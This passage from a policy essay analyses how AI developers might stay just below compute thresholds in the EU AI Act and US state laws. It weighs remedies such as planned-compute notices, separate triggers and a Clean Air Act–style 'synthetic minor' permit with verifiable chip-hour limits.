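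The lower edge of the band would also be a threshold, but developers would have less reason to stay under it. In the earlier model, how far a firm will shrink to avoid a duty is proportional to the square root of the duty's cost, F. If the report cost 1 percent as much as the full duties, developers would shrink only a tenth as far to avoid it. Two large agencies went years without sending EPA the SM-80 lists it asks for, so the law would have to require developers to report. In the EU the change would be small, since developers of general-purpose models must already document their training compute for the AI Office.

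The EU already requires developers to notify regulators once they know that a model will pass the trigger. According to the Act's preamble, developers know this before training ends because they reserve computing power well ahead. Regulators could ask every developer with a large cluster for its planned compute totals, including developers that plan to stay below the trigger. If a developer planned 1.5 × 10^25 operations and then stopped at 9.9 × 10^24, the AI Office would have direct evidence of avoidance. Regulators could check the reported plans against cloud contracts and investor presentations, as they use loan applications to check for sham air permits. But notices would not reveal avoidance by a developer that planned a smaller model from the start, just as most hog farmers who avoided regulation chose smaller farms from the start.

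**Designation below the threshold.** The Commission's power to designate smaller models reduces the benefit of staying under 10^25. But if the chance of designation is 20 percent, avoidance still saves 80 percent of F on average, and the range above the threshold from which developers would shrink their runs narrows by about 11 percent. The chance would have to be 75 percent to halve that range. Since the Commission has given this power low priority, the present chance is probably small.

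The revenue test in the American laws is hard to avoid, because few firms would turn away sales to stay under $500 million. But it exempts a well-funded start-up that has trained a very large model and not yet sold much. A test based on spending would cover that company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that California's vetoed 2024 bill set a $100 million threshold for training cost.

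How a law combines two tests matters as much as the thresholds it sets. The vetoed bill covered a new model only if it exceeded both $100 million and 10^26 operations, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying below either one. The 2022 chip rules had the same weakness, and Nvidia used it by cutting only bandwidth. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends separate triggers, either of which would be enough for coverage. In its example, machine-written training data is cheap but uses a lot of compute, while data written by people is expensive and uses none, so a developer can lower one total by raising the other. That exchange no longer helps when either total can trigger coverage.

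Meyers and colleagues suggest counting users instead of compute, which they consider much harder to game. A developer would have to turn customers away to stay below such a threshold. But a model can exceed a user threshold only after release, too late for any duty that should apply during training. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project behind the paper.

The European Commission can change the European trigger, and California must review its definitions every year, which gives lobbyists a regular date to press for changes. A threshold that might be lowered makes it riskier to plan a series of models just below it, as Nvidia found when the US government restricted its H20 chip. But if developers expect the threshold to rise, they have more reason to stay below it for a year and wait.

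One alternative is a trigger set as a share of the largest model's compute, such as a tenth. Developers don't know in advance how large their rivals' models will be, so they would find it harder to aim just below the trigger, but also harder to know whether they were complying. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates this trade-off on a computer. In the simulation, clear, calculable rules can help firms find the legal boundary faster and then copy each other. Its figures are invented, so it shows only that the effect is possible. Most AI developers can already work out their own compute totals, and a vague trigger would mainly burden the honest ones.

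### A "synthetic minor" training run

None of these remedies requires a developer to commit in advance to keeping a model below the threshold. The Clean Air Act's synthetic minor permit sets this kind of requirement for factories, and a similar limit for a training run would need the same elements.

Suppose a developer with 10,000 H100 chips agrees to use no more than 9 × 10^24 operations on a model. At 35 percent of rated speed, the chips could do about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in a year, which is above both triggers. The promise matters for the same reason as the cap on the 40 backup generators, because the equipment could exceed the threshold without it.

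| | Bare cap | Limit that an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.1 million chip-hours, at no more than 35 percent of rated speed |
| Period | None stated | The model's whole life, including training after release |
| Method | None stated | Automatic logs from the chips, compared with the cloud provider's bills |
| Record | None stated | A list of every run that contributed, including data generation and any model it learned from |

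A limit on chip-hours alone would fail the way the production limits on wood pellet mills did, because those limits relied on the wrong emission rate. If better software raised the chips to 45 percent of their rated speed, 7.1 million chip-hours would produce 1.16 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would pass the trigger while staying within its limit. A regulator could assume that every chip runs at full speed unless the developer shows otherwise. That would lower the cap to about 2.5 million chip-hours and give developers a strong reason to install proper metering.

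Deciding which runs belong to a model would probably be harder than counting the computing hours. Developers run many experiments on shared clusters, and some experiments produce data or software for several models at once. The permit would need to set out in advance how to divide the hours for shared work among models, and it would need a rule for later training. An equivalent of the Clean Air Act's rule on relaxed limits would bar the developer from releasing the larger version until it had completed all the evaluations it had avoided.

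Nobody appears to have proposed such a permit. The nearest equivalents are the caps in proposals for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of these proposals, and the four that give figures would all ban training runs above a fixed size, from 10^24 operations in the strictest to 10^27 in two others. Three of the four also set a lower threshold, between 10^22 and 10^25, above which developers would need a licence or monitoring. Two also limit how fast a cluster may run. In one, the fastest legal cluster would need 116 days at full speed to reach the cap, so inspectors would have months to notice a run heading over it. These caps would bind everyone, whereas a synthetic minor accepts a cap voluntarily in return for lighter duties.

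Developers also have little reason to ask for a permit under the present laws. A factory owner needs a binding limit to avoid major status, but an AI developer with a huge cluster can stay under the trigger by ending the training run in time. The permit would be worth having only if the law presumed that anyone with a large enough cluster will pass the trigger, or offered something in return for the cap. The Commission could promise not to designate a capped model unless new evidence of danger appeared. It could also allow a separate amount of compute for safety training, so that a developer close to the trigger would no longer have a reason to skip it.
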